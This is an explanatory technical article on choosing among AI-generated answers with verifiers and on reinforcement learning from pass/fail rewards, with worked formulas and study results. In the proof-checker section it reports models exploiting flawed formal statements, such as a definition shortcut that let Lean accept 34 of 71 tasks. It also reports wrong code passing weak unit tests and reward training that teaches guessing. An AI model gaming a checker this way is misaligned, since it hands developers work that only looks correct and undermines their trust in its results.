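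The ceiling was already a concern in 2024, when some researchers hoped that weak models could match strong ones by making enough attempts. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) had models write short programs and used the benchmarks' own tests as the verifier. They then used larger test suites to find which of the accepted programs were wrong. For some weak models, accepted programs were correct less often than GPT-4o's first attempts, so those models could not have matched GPT-4o with any number of attempts.

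Stroebl and colleagues also assigned a penalty for submitting a wrong program. With this penalty, the best number of attempts was often below ten, even if computation was free. Problems that need many attempts tend to be hard, so a program that first passes on a late attempt is more likely to be wrong. If the penalty is larger than the benefit of a correct program, the best number of attempts with a weak model can be zero.

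Programs that passed the tests were more likely to be correct if a stronger model wrote them, even though the tests caught a smaller share of stronger models' mistakes. On one of the two benchmarks, Iyengar found that the false positive rate (the share of wrong programs that passed) rose from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, a weak model, to 31% for GPT-4o. Both can be true because strong models write far fewer wrong programs.

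### How much of the gap real selectors close

Majority voting soon stops improving as attempts are added. In Iyengar's data for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MATH, coverage climbs to 98% with more attempts, while the vote's accuracy stays near 43%. Bay and Yearick (2026) explain in *When More Sampling Hurts* that the vote settles on the model's most common answer, whether or not that answer is right. Suppose a model gives the correct answer 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 40% of the time. Ten attempts will include a correct answer 97% of the time, but with enough attempts the vote will almost always choose the wrong one, making it less accurate than a single attempt.

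Several experiments compare verifiers' choices with always choosing the best attempt. Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2026), in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, combined 33 open judges and reward models into Weaver, which chose among 100 answers from Llama 3.3 70B on four tests of mathematics, science and general knowledge. In *Selecting or Solving?* (2026), a second model watched a long video and chose among eight answers that Qwen3.5-27B gave to a question about it. Hu (2026), in *Oracle Gap and Signal Fidelity*, compared ways to choose among five programs that Qwen3.6-35B wrote for each coding problem.

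| Experiment and selector | Attempts | One attempt | Majority vote | Selector | Perfect choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saad-Falcon and colleagues: Weaver | 100 | 68.4% | 72.2% | 87.7% | 91.9% |
| *Selecting or Solving?*: GPT-5.6 Sol | 8 | 55.6% | 58.9% | 62.0% | 78.8% |
| Hu: language model | 5 | 72.3% | – | 75.8% | 84.1% |
| Hu: tests written by a model | 5 | 72.3% | – | 75.0% | 84.1% |
| Hu: public tests | 5 | 72.3% | – | 80.5% | 84.1% |

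Weaver achieved about four fifths of the possible improvement over a single attempt, while GPT-5.6 Sol achieved little more than a quarter. Weaver's advantage came largely from how it weighted its verifiers. Averaging the scores of ten highly ranked reward models gave 69.1%, barely better than taking the first answer. Weaver converts each verifier's scores into yes/no votes, drops the poor verifiers, and estimates the accuracy of the rest from how often they agree with each other. It needs correct labels for only about 1% of the questions, but it assumes that the verifiers make errors independently. Running so many verifiers on 100 answers takes a lot of computation, so Saad-Falcon and colleagues also trained a small model to imitate the combined score. It kept 98.7% of Weaver's accuracy and cut the computation needed for checking by up to 99.97%.

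Weaver's success does not carry over to every test. It did poorly on a set of very hard competition problems because so few of the candidates were correct, as the formula for the ceiling would predict. Iyengar applied Weaver's published scores to answers from a slightly older Llama model. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, choosing the top-scored answer gave 86% to 93% accuracy, against about 81% for ordinary judges. On GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, it gave about 43%, less than a single call to one judge (46% to 49%). Saad-Falcon and colleagues had reported 72.1% on a subset of GPQA with a different generator. A developer would therefore need to test such a selector on the actual task and generator before relying on it.

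The video experiment also measured how well each verifier answered without seeing the candidates, which helps separate choosing from solving. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 54.1% alone and 62.0% when it chose among Qwen's answers, so the combination beat either model alone. Its 3.1-point lead over the vote is less certain, because a verifier can ignore the candidates and give its own answer, which the usual scoring credits if it is right. When *Selecting or Solving?* counted only answers that were among the candidates, the lead was no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

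The four weaker verifiers in that comparison did no better than the vote. Phi-3.5-Vision, for example, scored 32.5% answering alone and 51.8% choosing among the candidates, which was still 7.1 points below the vote. On another video test, Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 beat the vote by 7.9 points when choosing, but it would have scored 1.1 points higher by answering the questions itself. Its gain over the vote therefore came from using a better model, not from having candidates to choose from.

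Luck can account for much of the coverage on multiple-choice tests. The main video questions have six options, so eight random guesses would include the right one 77% of the time, close to the 78.8% listed for perfect choice. Coverage is a more meaningful target for computer programs, which rarely pass a full set of tests by chance.

Hu's results show that selectors can also do harm. Across 2,888 cases, a language model from the same family as the generator replaced a wrong first program with a correct one 199 times and a correct one with a wrong one 98 times. Model-written tests corrected 80 cases and spoiled 2, while the public tests supplied with each problem corrected 235 and spoiled none. The public tests provided reliable information from outside the generator, whereas tests written by a model can repeat the model's misunderstandings.

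A selector also cannot help if all the candidates are the same. On the hardest subset of GPQA, Hu's generator gave the same answer all five times on 87.5% of the questions. Coverage was only 3.0 points above the accuracy of the first answer, and choosing with a language model lowered accuracy by 1.7 points.

A trained verifier can choose almost perfectly on a narrow task. Korman (2026), in *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data*, trained a small model to reconstruct the generator's reasoning from its answer. At test time, this model scored each candidate by how probable its reasoning was given its answer. On Countdown, a puzzle where the player combines four numbers to reach a target, accuracy rose from 75.3% with voting to 96.9% with this method. The method added little on grade-school maths problems. A Countdown answer is an arithmetic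 expression, which gives the verifier far more to check than a single number would, though an ordinary program could check it perfectly.

### Why more checking does not close the gap

If a verifier's scores vary from one reading to the next, averaging several readings should make them more reliable. Buvanesh and colleagues tested how far this goes when a model ranks its own candidates. They looked at every pair of one correct and one wrong candidate and measured how often the wrong one scored at least as high. If this happens with probability e when the scoring is repeated, the error splits into two parts:

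e = e² + e(1 − e)

The first part is squared bias, which reflects consistent mistakes, and the second is variance, which reflects inconsistency. Suppose the model ranks one pair wrongly 30% of the time and another pair wrongly 70% of the time. Averaging many scores removes the variance for both pairs. The first pair will then usually be in the right order, but the second will be wrong even more often than before.

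The experiments used two fairly small models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3.5-4B, on mathematics, programming and puzzles, with 128 candidates per problem. As the researchers used more computation for scoring, variance generally fell, while bias fell at first and then levelled off. They estimate that with ever more computation, bias would make up 91% to 99% of the remaining ranking error. Even their best method averaged 14.3 points below coverage. These figures may not hold for larger models, or for verifiers that did not generate the candidates.

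Changing the verifier's input helped more than repeating the same question. Buvanesh and colleagues divided the candidates into random groups of four, had the model score each group together, and averaged each candidate's scores over several rounds of new groups. On mathematics and puzzles, this raised peak accuracy by 2 to 7 points over the best rival method and matched that method's peak with 17% to 41% less compute. On programming problems, peak accuracy was about the same. Comparing several solutions can expose a mistake that looks plausible in isolation, but groups of eight increased bias on the programming problems.

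Asking other models does not necessarily remove consistent mistakes either, since different judges often accept the same wrong answers. Iyengar gives an exact condition for when this makes repeated checking harmful. Suppose a program calls a judge k times on each candidate, with k odd, and accepts the candidate if most of the calls do. Let T₁ and F₁ be the true and false positive rates for one call, and Tₖ and Fₖ the rates for the majority of k calls. The precision ceiling is then

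p Tₖ / (p Tₖ + (1 − p) Fₖ)

For a given problem, this depends only on the ratio of Fₖ to Tₖ. Majority voting by judges therefore lowers the ceiling exactly when

Fₖ / F₁ > Tₖ / T₁

Majority voting does harm when it increases wrong acceptances by a larger factor than correct ones. This can happen because voting amplifies whichever verdict each call is more likely to give. If each call accepts a wrong answer with probability 0.6, a majority of nine accepts it 73% of the time, compared with 27% if the probability is 0.4. The effect of voting depends on which kind of wrong answer is more common and on how much voting increases the acceptance of correct answers.

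Iyengar measured both sides of the condition, using one of eight language models, chosen at random, as the judge for each call. On MATH-500, going from one call to nine raised the acceptance of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4% (a factor of 1.05) and of correct answers from 93.1% to 95.5% (a factor of 1.03). The ceiling fell on 61% of the problems, though the average hardly changed. The share of correct submissions changed by between −0.3 and +0.1 points, so nine times as much judging brought no benefit. A third of the 11,015 wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges.

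The same procedure worked on GPQA, where nine calls cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and raised that of correct answers by 7%. The share of correct submissions rose by 1.2 points with 4 candidates, 3.3 points with 16 and 4.8 points with 64. Fewer judges accepted the same wrong answers there, so a majority vote could reject more of them.

No fixed rule for dividing a budget between attempts and checks suits both tests. Iyengar proposes measuring solve rates and verifier errors on a small labelled sample, then using the formula to choose a plan. In each setting tested, a version of this method came within 0.8 points of the best plan in hindsight, while every fixed rule lost at least 2.5 points in at least one setting. The developer needs human labels or an answer key for the sample and has to repeat the measurement when the generator changes.

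A selector can't submit anything better than the best candidate on its list, no matter how good the checking is, whereas a critic's comments can help the generator improve on its existing work.

### Searching against a proof checker

A verifier that never accepts a wrong candidate has no precision ceiling. With an FPR of zero, a and s are equal, and the formula becomes

success = 1 − (1 − TPR × p)^N

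Success then keeps rising toward 100% on any problem that the generator can solve at all, and rejecting some correct candidates only slows the rise. Verifiers differ greatly in their error rates, and proof checkers come closest to this ideal. The best known is Lean, a language in which people or models write proofs as code. Its checking program confirms that each step of a proof follows from the rules of logic, so nobody has to trust the proof's author.

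*Pythagoras-Prover* (2026) uses best-of-N with Lean as the checker. The model writes each proof without using its earlier failures, and Lean checks every attempt. On PutnamBench, a set of 672 competition problems in formal notation, it solved 59 problems with 64 attempts each and 93 with 2,048. Picking one proof out of 2,048 takes at most 11 bits of information. Because Lean recognises any valid proof, the number solved equals coverage. The limit is therefore the generator, which needed 32 times as many attempts to solve 34 more problems.

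A proof checker can also verify answers to questions nobody has solved. *OEIS Open* (Adamczewski, 2026), a study from the research group Epoch AI, gave language models 492 open conjectures about sequences of whole numbers. A model could prove either the conjecture or its negation, and only a proof that passed the checker counted. Claude Opus 4.8 resolved 147 of them with at most $50 of computation per conjecture. Claude Fable 5 resolved 44 of a random 100 with at most $200 per conjecture. The share resolved grew by roughly ten percentage points for each tenfold increase in spending, with no clear plateau. Most of the conjectures had probably received little attention from mathematicians.

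The models could run Lean while they worked and use its error messages to repair a proof, so this was not pure selection. The final verdict was still pass or fail, and it required no answer key.

Lean checks whether a proof establishes a formal statement, but not whether that statement means what a mathematician intended, and models can exploit the difference. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites a project in which Lean accepted 34 of 71 tasks through a shortcut in a definition. To guard against such shortcuts, Adamczewski added a checker that compares the statement and its definitions with a trusted copy and allows only three standard axioms. A second checker later rejected the proofs for five conjectures whose formal statements had a defect and accepted two that the first had rejected, reducing Claude Opus 4.8's total from 147 to 144.

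If the statement is flawed, a proof checker can still accept wrong answers it is supposed to rule out, and a long search gives a model more chances to find the flaw. People therefore still have to check the statement and its definitions, which are usually far shorter than the proof.

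## Pass/fail rewards in reasoning training

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses pass/fail marks from an automatic check to train the model that generates the answers. Selecting the best of many attempts leaves that model unchanged, so the next hard problem needs another search. Gupta and Joshi trace the name RLVR to Tülu 3, a 2024 training recipe from the Allen Institute for AI, and the method's popularity to DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. Most open reasoning models now depend on RLVR.

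### From marks to a changed model

The usual algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). It handles each problem in four steps:

1. The policy (the model in training) writes a group of attempts, often 8 or 16.
2. A program compares each final answer with an answer key, or runs each piece of code against tests, and gives a reward of 1 or 0.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the attempt's advantage.
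4. The algorithm changes the model's weights so that the words of attempts with a positive advantage become more likely and those of attempts with a negative advantage less likely. A larger advantage produces a larger change.

For attempt i with reward rᵢ, the advantage is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean) / (standard deviation)

Suppose the policy makes eight attempts and gets two right. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. Each correct attempt has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one has −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58. Other groups of eight give these values:

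| Correct attempts | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 8 | – | 0 |
| 1 of 8 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 of 8 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 of 8 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 of 8 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 of 8 | 0 | – |

A rare success or failure has a strong effect on the policy. If all eight marks are the same, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero, so the policy learns nothing from the group, whether it solved the problem every time or never. DAPO, a variant of the algorithm, discards such groups. Another variant, Dr. GRPO, omits the division by the standard deviation.

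Every word in an attempt receives the same advantage. If a correct solution contains a wrong step that the policy later corrected, training makes that wrong step more likely along with the rest of the solution. Only a comparison across many attempts can separate the steps that helped from the incidental ones.

### How large the gains are

In *SimpleRL-Zoo*, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025) applied one simple recipe to ten open base models, which had only learned to predict the next word of existing text. The models had between 0.5 and 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model). They used about 8,000 maths problems per model and gave a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Average accuracy on six maths tests rose for every model, by between 9 and 22 percentage points. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B went from 10.6% to 22.0%, and Qwen2.5-7B, from the Chinese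 company Alibaba, went from 40.3% to 55.2%.

Part of such a gain comes from the model learning to stop and state its answer, rather than from better reasoning, because base models often ramble past the answer or ignore the instructions. This probably helps explain why Llama's accuracy rose from 39.7% to 79.2% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, but only from 13.6% to 23.0% on the competition problems of MATH-500. Trained models also tend to write more. One of the ten models went from about 300 tokens per answer to over 1,200 within 80 training steps, so it was using about four times as much computation on each problem.

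The same kind of reward achieves more with a stronger starting model. In *Ring-Zero*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained two base models in the same way, rewarding correct answers and correct formatting. The trillion-parameter model scored 89.1% on the 2024 AIME competition after 3,600 steps, while the 104-billion-parameter model scored 71.7% after 5,200 steps. On the 2026 competition, which took place after many earlier models had finished training, the larger model scored 84.2% at the end of the first training stage.

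### How little information the marks carry

A pass/fail mark carries at most one bit of information, and the model receives it only after finishing an attempt. *LoRA Without Regret*, a study by the American AI company Thinking Machines, adds up this information over whole training runs. In one of the company's own experiments, a model made 32 attempts at each of about 10,000 maths problems, so its marks carried at most about 320,000 bits, or 40 kilobytes. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the version of DeepSeek's model that learned from such rewards without any worked examples, made 5.3 million attempts, so its marks would fit in 0.7 megabytes.

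Toby Ord's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) compares pass/fail rewards with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. Identifying one token from a vocabulary of 50,000 to 100,000 takes about 16 bits. A model that has already learned a lot can partly predict the next token from context, so Ord estimates that each token supplies about 3 bits for most of pretraining. A pass/fail reward supplies at most 1 bit per attempt. DeepSeek's reasoning models wrote 12,000 to 23,000 tokens per competition problem, so pass/fail training on such problems yields less than 1 bit per 10,000 generated tokens. Ord guesses that an attempt at a software task that takes a person an hour or more runs to a million tokens, which would mean less than 1 bit per million.

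By these figures, a token of pretraining provides at least 30,000 times as much information as a token of reasoning training, and about three million times as much on the long tasks. This counts each attempt as one bit, but a pass/fail reward carries a full bit only when the model succeeds half the time.

Ord cautions that the figures are upper limits on what a model could learn, and that a model may learn much less in either kind of training. Partial credit could raise the limit for reinforcement learning, though a model might not extract more than a few useful bits from a finer score. The bits also differ in value. Success or failure at a task nearly always matters to someone who wants the task done, whereas the exact wording of a hasty internet comment is worth very little.

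Reasoning training has clearly worked despite its low information rate, but Ord conjectures that the low rate makes the gains narrower. Pretraining covers every topic people have written about, so a model that improved at one thing usually improved at many others. Reinforcement learning can greatly improve a model on the tasks it trains on while adding little elsewhere. Ord cites DeepMind's game-playing systems as precedents. Training on one Atari game usually made it harder to learn another, and a system that was superhuman at Go could not play tic-tac-toe. If he is right, new models will less often turn out to have abilities that nobody trained them for.

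The evidence is mixed on whether training on one subject improves performance in others. Zeng and colleagues trained only on maths and report that their models also did well on tests of instruction following, general knowledge and science. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) cites a comparison across subjects that fits the conjecture better. In that comparison, mathematics, programming and science, which pretraining covers well, improved even when the training was on other subjects, while logic puzzles, simulation and work with tables improved mainly when the training included them.

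### Training thirteen numbers

If pass/fail marks carry so little information, the change they make to a model might be small too. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) tested how small that change could be. They froze all 7.6 billion parameters of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and added an adjustment that depended on only 13 trainable numbers, which took up 26 bytes at two bytes each. Fixed random matrices spread the effect of those numbers across the network's layers.

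Reinforcement learning with pass/fail rewards brought the model to 91% on GSM8K with 13 trainable numbers and 95% with 120. When the researchers instead trained the model to imitate written solutions word by word, it reached only 83% with 13 numbers and 84% with 120. Imitation needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to match reinforcement learning.

The paper gives two starting scores for the untrained model, and the gain from the 13 numbers depends on which is used. The score in the text is 76%, which would make the gain 15 points. The score in a table is 88.2%, rising to 91.8% after training, a gain of less than 4 points. The table's baseline comes from Zeng and colleagues, who measured it on the base version of Qwen2.5-7B. Morris and colleagues trained the Instruct version, which Alibaba had already taught to follow instructions, and the 76% appears to be their own measurement of that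 version.

The untrained model can score higher than either figure. The *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) gives 91.6% for the Instruct version in Alibaba's own test, about the same as the result with 13 numbers. Much of the 15-point gain may therefore have come from getting the model to respond in the way this test setup required. The 95% result with 120 numbers is harder to explain this way.

Comparisons among the researchers' own training runs avoid the baseline problem. In runs on harder problems, the average score across six maths tests was 50.1% with 13 trainable numbers, 53.2% with 196 and 54.6% with about 100,000. Training nearly 8,000 times as many numbers added only 4.5 points.

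The size of the update also limits how much the model can have learned. Anyone with the original model and the fixed matrices could rebuild the trained model from 26 bytes, or 208 bits. Whatever the model retained from the roughly 90,000 marks it received in training on GSM8K (four attempts at each of 7,500 problems, three times over) therefore fits in 208 bits. That is far too little to describe how to do arithmetic or read a word problem, so the model must already have been able to do both.

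An update this small cannot store the answers to thousands of training problems either, so success on those problems should carry over to new ones. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, made this idea precise. If C is the length of the update in bits and m the number of training problems, then with 95% confidence, accuracy on new problems of the same kind is lower than accuracy on the training problems by at most about

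√((C ln 2 + 2 ln C + ln 40) / 2m)

when the model makes many attempts at each problem. With 208 bits and 7,500 problems, this comes to 10 percentage points. The guarantee assumes that the original model had not already seen the training problems, which is uncertain for Qwen models.

Zhu and colleagues also found that tiny updates work outside mathematics. They first trained a four-billion-parameter Qwen model with pass/fail rewards and a much larger update. A second copy then learned from the first using a tiny update. Bridgewater (2026), the investment firm that supported the research, says this update can be compressed to "a few kilobytes". The second copy kept 84% to 97% of the first one's accuracy in mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries.

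Morris and colleagues found that Llama models needed about ten times as many trainable parameters as Qwen models to reach the same performance, and barely improved with fewer than five. They suggest that Qwen's pretraining data may have included similar problems. Thinking Machines chose Llama for its main experiments to reduce that risk, and found that an update with three million parameters learned as well from pass/fail rewards as an update to all eight billion. Three million is far more than 13, but less than a thousandth of the model.

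### Why a few bits might be enough

One hypothesis is that the few bits in pass/fail marks are so useful because they depend only on success, the outcome the developer wants. A written solution contains thousands of bits, but most of them determine wording, layout and the choice among equally good methods. A model that learns by imitation has to absorb all of this, because nothing in the text shows which parts are essential.

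Morris and colleagues propose a version of this to explain their results. Suppose a policy makes 1,000 attempts and checks its work in half of them. It succeeds in 60% of the attempts with a check and 40% of those without, so the correct attempts include about 300 with a check and 200 without. A habit that makes no difference, such as opening with a certain phrase, would appear about equally often in right and wrong attempts. The gap of 100 is about six times what random variation would typically produce. A thousand one-bit marks are therefore plenty to show that checking helps, even though no single mark shows why an attempt succeeded.

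The comparison with imitation does not prove the hypothesis, because the two methods differed in more than the amount of information. In reinforcement learning, the model learned from its own text, whereas in the imitation runs it learned from someone else's solutions and also had to copy their style. Zhu and colleagues removed that difference by letting the second copy write its own attempts while the first copy gave feedback on every token. With the same number of training steps on maths problems, this gave rewards about 10% higher on average than training the same tiny update directly on pass/fail marks. Detailed feedback can therefore work well even in a tiny update if it concerns the right behaviour. However, the first copy had learned that behaviour from pass/fail marks, so the detailed feedback still depended partly on them.

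Morris and colleagues also offer the simpler explanation that the model already had the knowledge and needed only a change of style. Writing longer answers improves accuracy in mathematics, and a handful of numbers may be enough to make a model do it. Both explanations could be true, since a few bits of relevant information could select a useful style. Both also imply that pass/fail training depends heavily on what the model can do beforehand.

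### The barrier at zero

A policy that never solves a problem gets only zeros, and GRPO learns nothing from a group of zeros. If the policy succeeds with probability p, all eight attempts in a group get the same reward with probability p⁸ + (1 − p)⁸. The eight rewards can carry at most 8H(p) of information, where H(p) is the entropy of a single reward.

| Success rate p | Groups of eight with identical marks | Most information per group |
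|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.8% | 8 bits |
| 10% | 43% | 3.8 bits |
| 1% | 92% | 0.65 bits |
| 0.1% | 99.2% | 0.09 bits |

A policy with a success rate of one in a thousand generates about 1,000 attempts for every success. If the rate were one in a billion, training would never start in practice.

Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026), in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, proved a version of this for a simplified language model in which each problem has exactly one correct response. If the starting model produces that response with probability α, the number of marks needed to make the model reliable is roughly proportional to 1/α. For a response of N tokens with k options for each, a model that can only guess has α = k⁻ᴺ, so the number of marks grows exponentially with length. They also showed that, in the worst case, any method that learns only from marks on complete responses needs exponentially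 many of them to go well beyond what the starting model can do.

Marking each step stops the number of guesses needed from growing exponentially with the length of the solution. Suppose a solution has 20 steps with ten options at each, and only one sequence is right. Guessing whole solutions would take about 10²⁰ attempts on average. If a checker marked every step as the policy took it, guessing would take about ten tries per step, or 200 in all. Each mark is still a single bit, but the policy gets one for every step, and the marks show where an error lies. However, the checker has to recognise a good partial solution, which is much harder to automate than comparing a final answer with a key.

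Another way past the barrier is to start with easier problems. The model uses the same weights for every problem, so practice on easy ones can raise its success rate on hard ones from almost nothing to a level where the marks become informative. The theorem concerns the worst case and does not rule this out. Zeng and colleagues found that training failed when the problems were too hard for the base model, and Tang and colleagues began with easier problems and moved to harder ones. In both studies, people contributed to the result by choosing problems of suitable difficulty, and a count of the marks does not include that contribution.

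### New abilities or more reliable ones

Researchers disagree about whether pass/fail training gives a model new abilities or only makes it use existing ones more reliably. They usually test this by comparing the model's coverage (pass@k), the share of problems it solves at least once in k attempts, before and after training. If the untrained model matches the trained one when both get enough attempts, the training mainly reduced the number of attempts needed to find a correct answer.

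In several studies that Tu and colleagues review, the gap between trained and untrained models narrowed or vanished when both had the same number of attempts, and trained models also gave less varied answers. Other studies found gains that extra attempts could not easily reproduce, particularly after long training or with rewards designed to favour unusual solutions. Tu and colleagues still consider the method effective, although several well-known gains shrank substantially or disappeared when they reran published comparisons with equal numbers of attempts, the same prompts and the same versions of the tests.

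Zeng and colleagues' results suggest that training brought real improvement, at least for one model. They tested Mistral-Small-24B on two sets of competition problems before and after training, and the trained version's coverage was 13 to 30 points higher for every number of attempts up to 128. If training had only made the model more likely to give good answers it could already produce, the gap should have closed as the number of attempts grew.

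Tang and colleagues allowed many more attempts and saw both effects, one after the other. Coverage with 1,024 attempts rose early in training and then levelled off, while accuracy on a single attempt kept climbing. They conclude that training first uncovers dormant abilities and then makes them reliable. In their view, it cannot supply a concept or proof technique that pretraining left out.

Even a rise in coverage with 1,024 attempts does not prove that a model gained a new ability. A model that solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts has a 10% chance of solving it within 1,024. If training raises its success rate to one in 500, that chance becomes 87%. A researcher who tested each version 1,024 times would probably conclude that the model had learned to solve the problem, although the untrained model could already solve it, if rarely. The distinction between a new ability and a more reliable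 one therefore depends partly on how many attempts the researcher can run.

A user may value a rise from one success in 10,000 to one in two as much as a new ability, but the difference between them matters more for judging what the marks contributed. Where the untrained model occasionally succeeded, it wrote the first correct solutions itself, and the marks identified which ones to repeat. After several rounds of training, the model may combine such solutions into ones it would practically never have written before training. In that case, the marks made the new solutions reachable, though the model still had to write them.

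Some apparent gains come from answering more questions. Under a plain pass/fail reward, a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn zero, so a model loses nothing by guessing. Tu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct left 2,492 factual questions unanswered, while a reasoning model of the same size, trained by reinforcement learning, left 63. On the questions that all the compared models attempted, accuracy was about the same, at 17.4% and 17.1%. A third model, trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's answers, left 76 unanswered, so imitation can also pass on the tendency to guess. DeepSeek's own models also showed a real gain. Unanswered questions fell from 480 with the ordinary version to 81 with R1, while accuracy on shared questions rose from 27.5% to 34.6%.

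### Training on random marks

Training a model with random rewards can show how much of its improvement depends on the rewards being correct. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which random rewards raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, by 21.4 points on MATH-500. Correct rewards raised it by 29.1 points, only 7.7 more, even though random rewards carry no information about which answers are right. Llama and OLMo2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, gained little from random rewards.

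The result is surprising. If a coin toss decides each reward, an attempt's advantage doesn't depend on its content, so training should make any given behaviour more likely about as often as less likely.

One explanation for why random rewards can raise accuracy is clipping, a safety limit in the training algorithm. To keep training stable, GRPO usually stops rewarding a change once a token's probability has moved too far in one update, for example to 20% above its old value. A token with a probability of 1% reaches this limit at 1.2%, but a token with a probability of 90% can never reach it, because its limit would be 108%. Clipping therefore holds back increases in unlikely tokens more than in likely ones, so training on random rewards can strengthen whatever the model already tends to do. Accuracy rises if those tendencies are good. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that under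 random rewards, clipping mainly changes how varied the model's output is and doesn't help the model learn from the rewards.

Another explanation is that the model had seen the test problems. If Qwen2.5-Math memorised some of them in pretraining, any training that made its output more consistent could help it recall the answers. *Exploration vs Exploitation* notes that the model's developers acknowledged possible contamination, because the training and test problems in MATH are so similar. The paper also argues that its training problems do not overlap with the data behind Qwen2.5-Math. That makes memorised training problems a less likely cause in its experiments, but the model could still have seen the test problems.

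A more recent account emphasises the prompt and the starting model. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) describes random-reward training on strings of random tokens instead of maths problems. The tokens followed an instruction to solve a maths problem in one condition and stood alone in the other. The two conditions affected later accuracy in sharply different ways in a version of OLMo2, and the same pattern appeared in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. According to the paper, the instruction draws out useful behaviour, which some of the random updates then happen to reinforce. Two starting models also changed by different amounts when trained on identical attempts with identical random rewards.

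These explanations are compatible, and how much each contributes may differ between models. For example, clipping could strengthen a habit that the prompt brought out, and that habit could include recalling a memorised answer. In each case, the improvement comes from the model or the training procedure, because rewards assigned by coin toss contain no information about mathematics.

The results make experiments on Qwen models alone weak evidence for the power of pass/fail marks, including the 13-parameter experiment, whose best results came from Qwen. If the same training with random marks also brought the model to about 91%, the 26 bytes would mostly reflect a change in habits that needed no answer key, whereas if it stayed at 76%, the improvement would be due to the correct marks. Llama is a cleaner test because random rewards do little for it in the reported experiments. It still improved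 considerably with correct marks, reaching 85% on GSM8K in Morris and colleagues' experiments with about 500 trainable numbers, or one kilobyte.

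## What verifier errors do to training

Unlike marks assigned by coin toss, the checks that developers use are right most of the time, but the training algorithm treats a mistaken pass exactly like a deserved one. Gupta and Joshi surveyed 58 studies of checking errors. In some of them a policy learned well although nearly half of its marks were wrong, while in others an error that was rare at first ruined the policy. They attribute the difference mainly to whether the policy can learn to reproduce the error.

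### Which way verifiers err

Programs that compare a final answer with an answer key mostly err by rejecting correct work. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a checker that marks 12/36 wrong because the key has 1/3. According to Gupta and Joshi, at least 99% of the mathematics answers that such programs accept are correct, but the programs accept only 86% to 93% of the correct answers. On general science questions, the programs accept only 35% to 58% of the correct answers.

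How often a checker rejects correct answers depends heavily on how a developer sets it up. *Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) tested checkers on reference answers rewritten in mathematically identical forms, so every rejection was certain to be a mistake. Four configurations of widely used maths checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of these rewrites. Two configurations of the same software library disagreed on half of them. Researchers almost never report the configuration, although it affects both the marks a policy trains on and the score it gets afterwards.

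Unit tests err in the other direction, because a wrong program passes whenever no test exposes its fault. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of SWE-bench Verified in which an automated attacker, allowed several tries, found a wrong solution that passed the tests on 28.5% of the sampled tasks. Better tests are hard to produce automatically. When language models wrote tests to repair the weak ones, 61.9% of the new tests wrongly rejected the reference solution.

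Language models that act as verifiers often accept wrong answers, and people can even get some of them to accept empty ones. One exception, a reward model for mathematics, accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of correct ones. Error rates also vary with difficulty. A verifier without an answer key rejected 49.0% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter, so it most often withheld reward where correct attempts were most valuable.

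With Lean, the weak point is the formal statement, which may differ from the intended problem. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of five Lean benchmarks that lists 4,833 faults, 398 of them confirmed by machine proof. Some statements were trivially true, so proving them meant nothing, and others were impossible to prove, so no policy could earn a pass.

Cai and colleagues measured two verifiers on MATH-500:

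| Verifier | Correct answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted (FPR) | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | 10.4% | 0% | 0.90 |
| Language model | 16.2% | 33.6% | 0.50 |

Youden's J is 1 minus the sum of the two error rates. The language model's J is little more than half the rule's, mostly because the model passes a third of the wrong answers.

### Why J sets the direction of learning

Suppose a policy solves a problem with probability c, and the verifier's errors are random, meaning that they depend only on whether an attempt is correct. Correct attempts then earn an average mark of TPR and wrong ones an average of FPR, so the average mark over all attempts is

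q = FPR + J × c

GRPO subtracts the group's mean mark and divides by its standard deviation, which in a large group is σ = √(q(1 − q)). The expected advantages are therefore

correct attempt: (TPR − q) / σ = J (1 − c) / σ

wrong attempt: (FPR − q) / σ = −J c / σ

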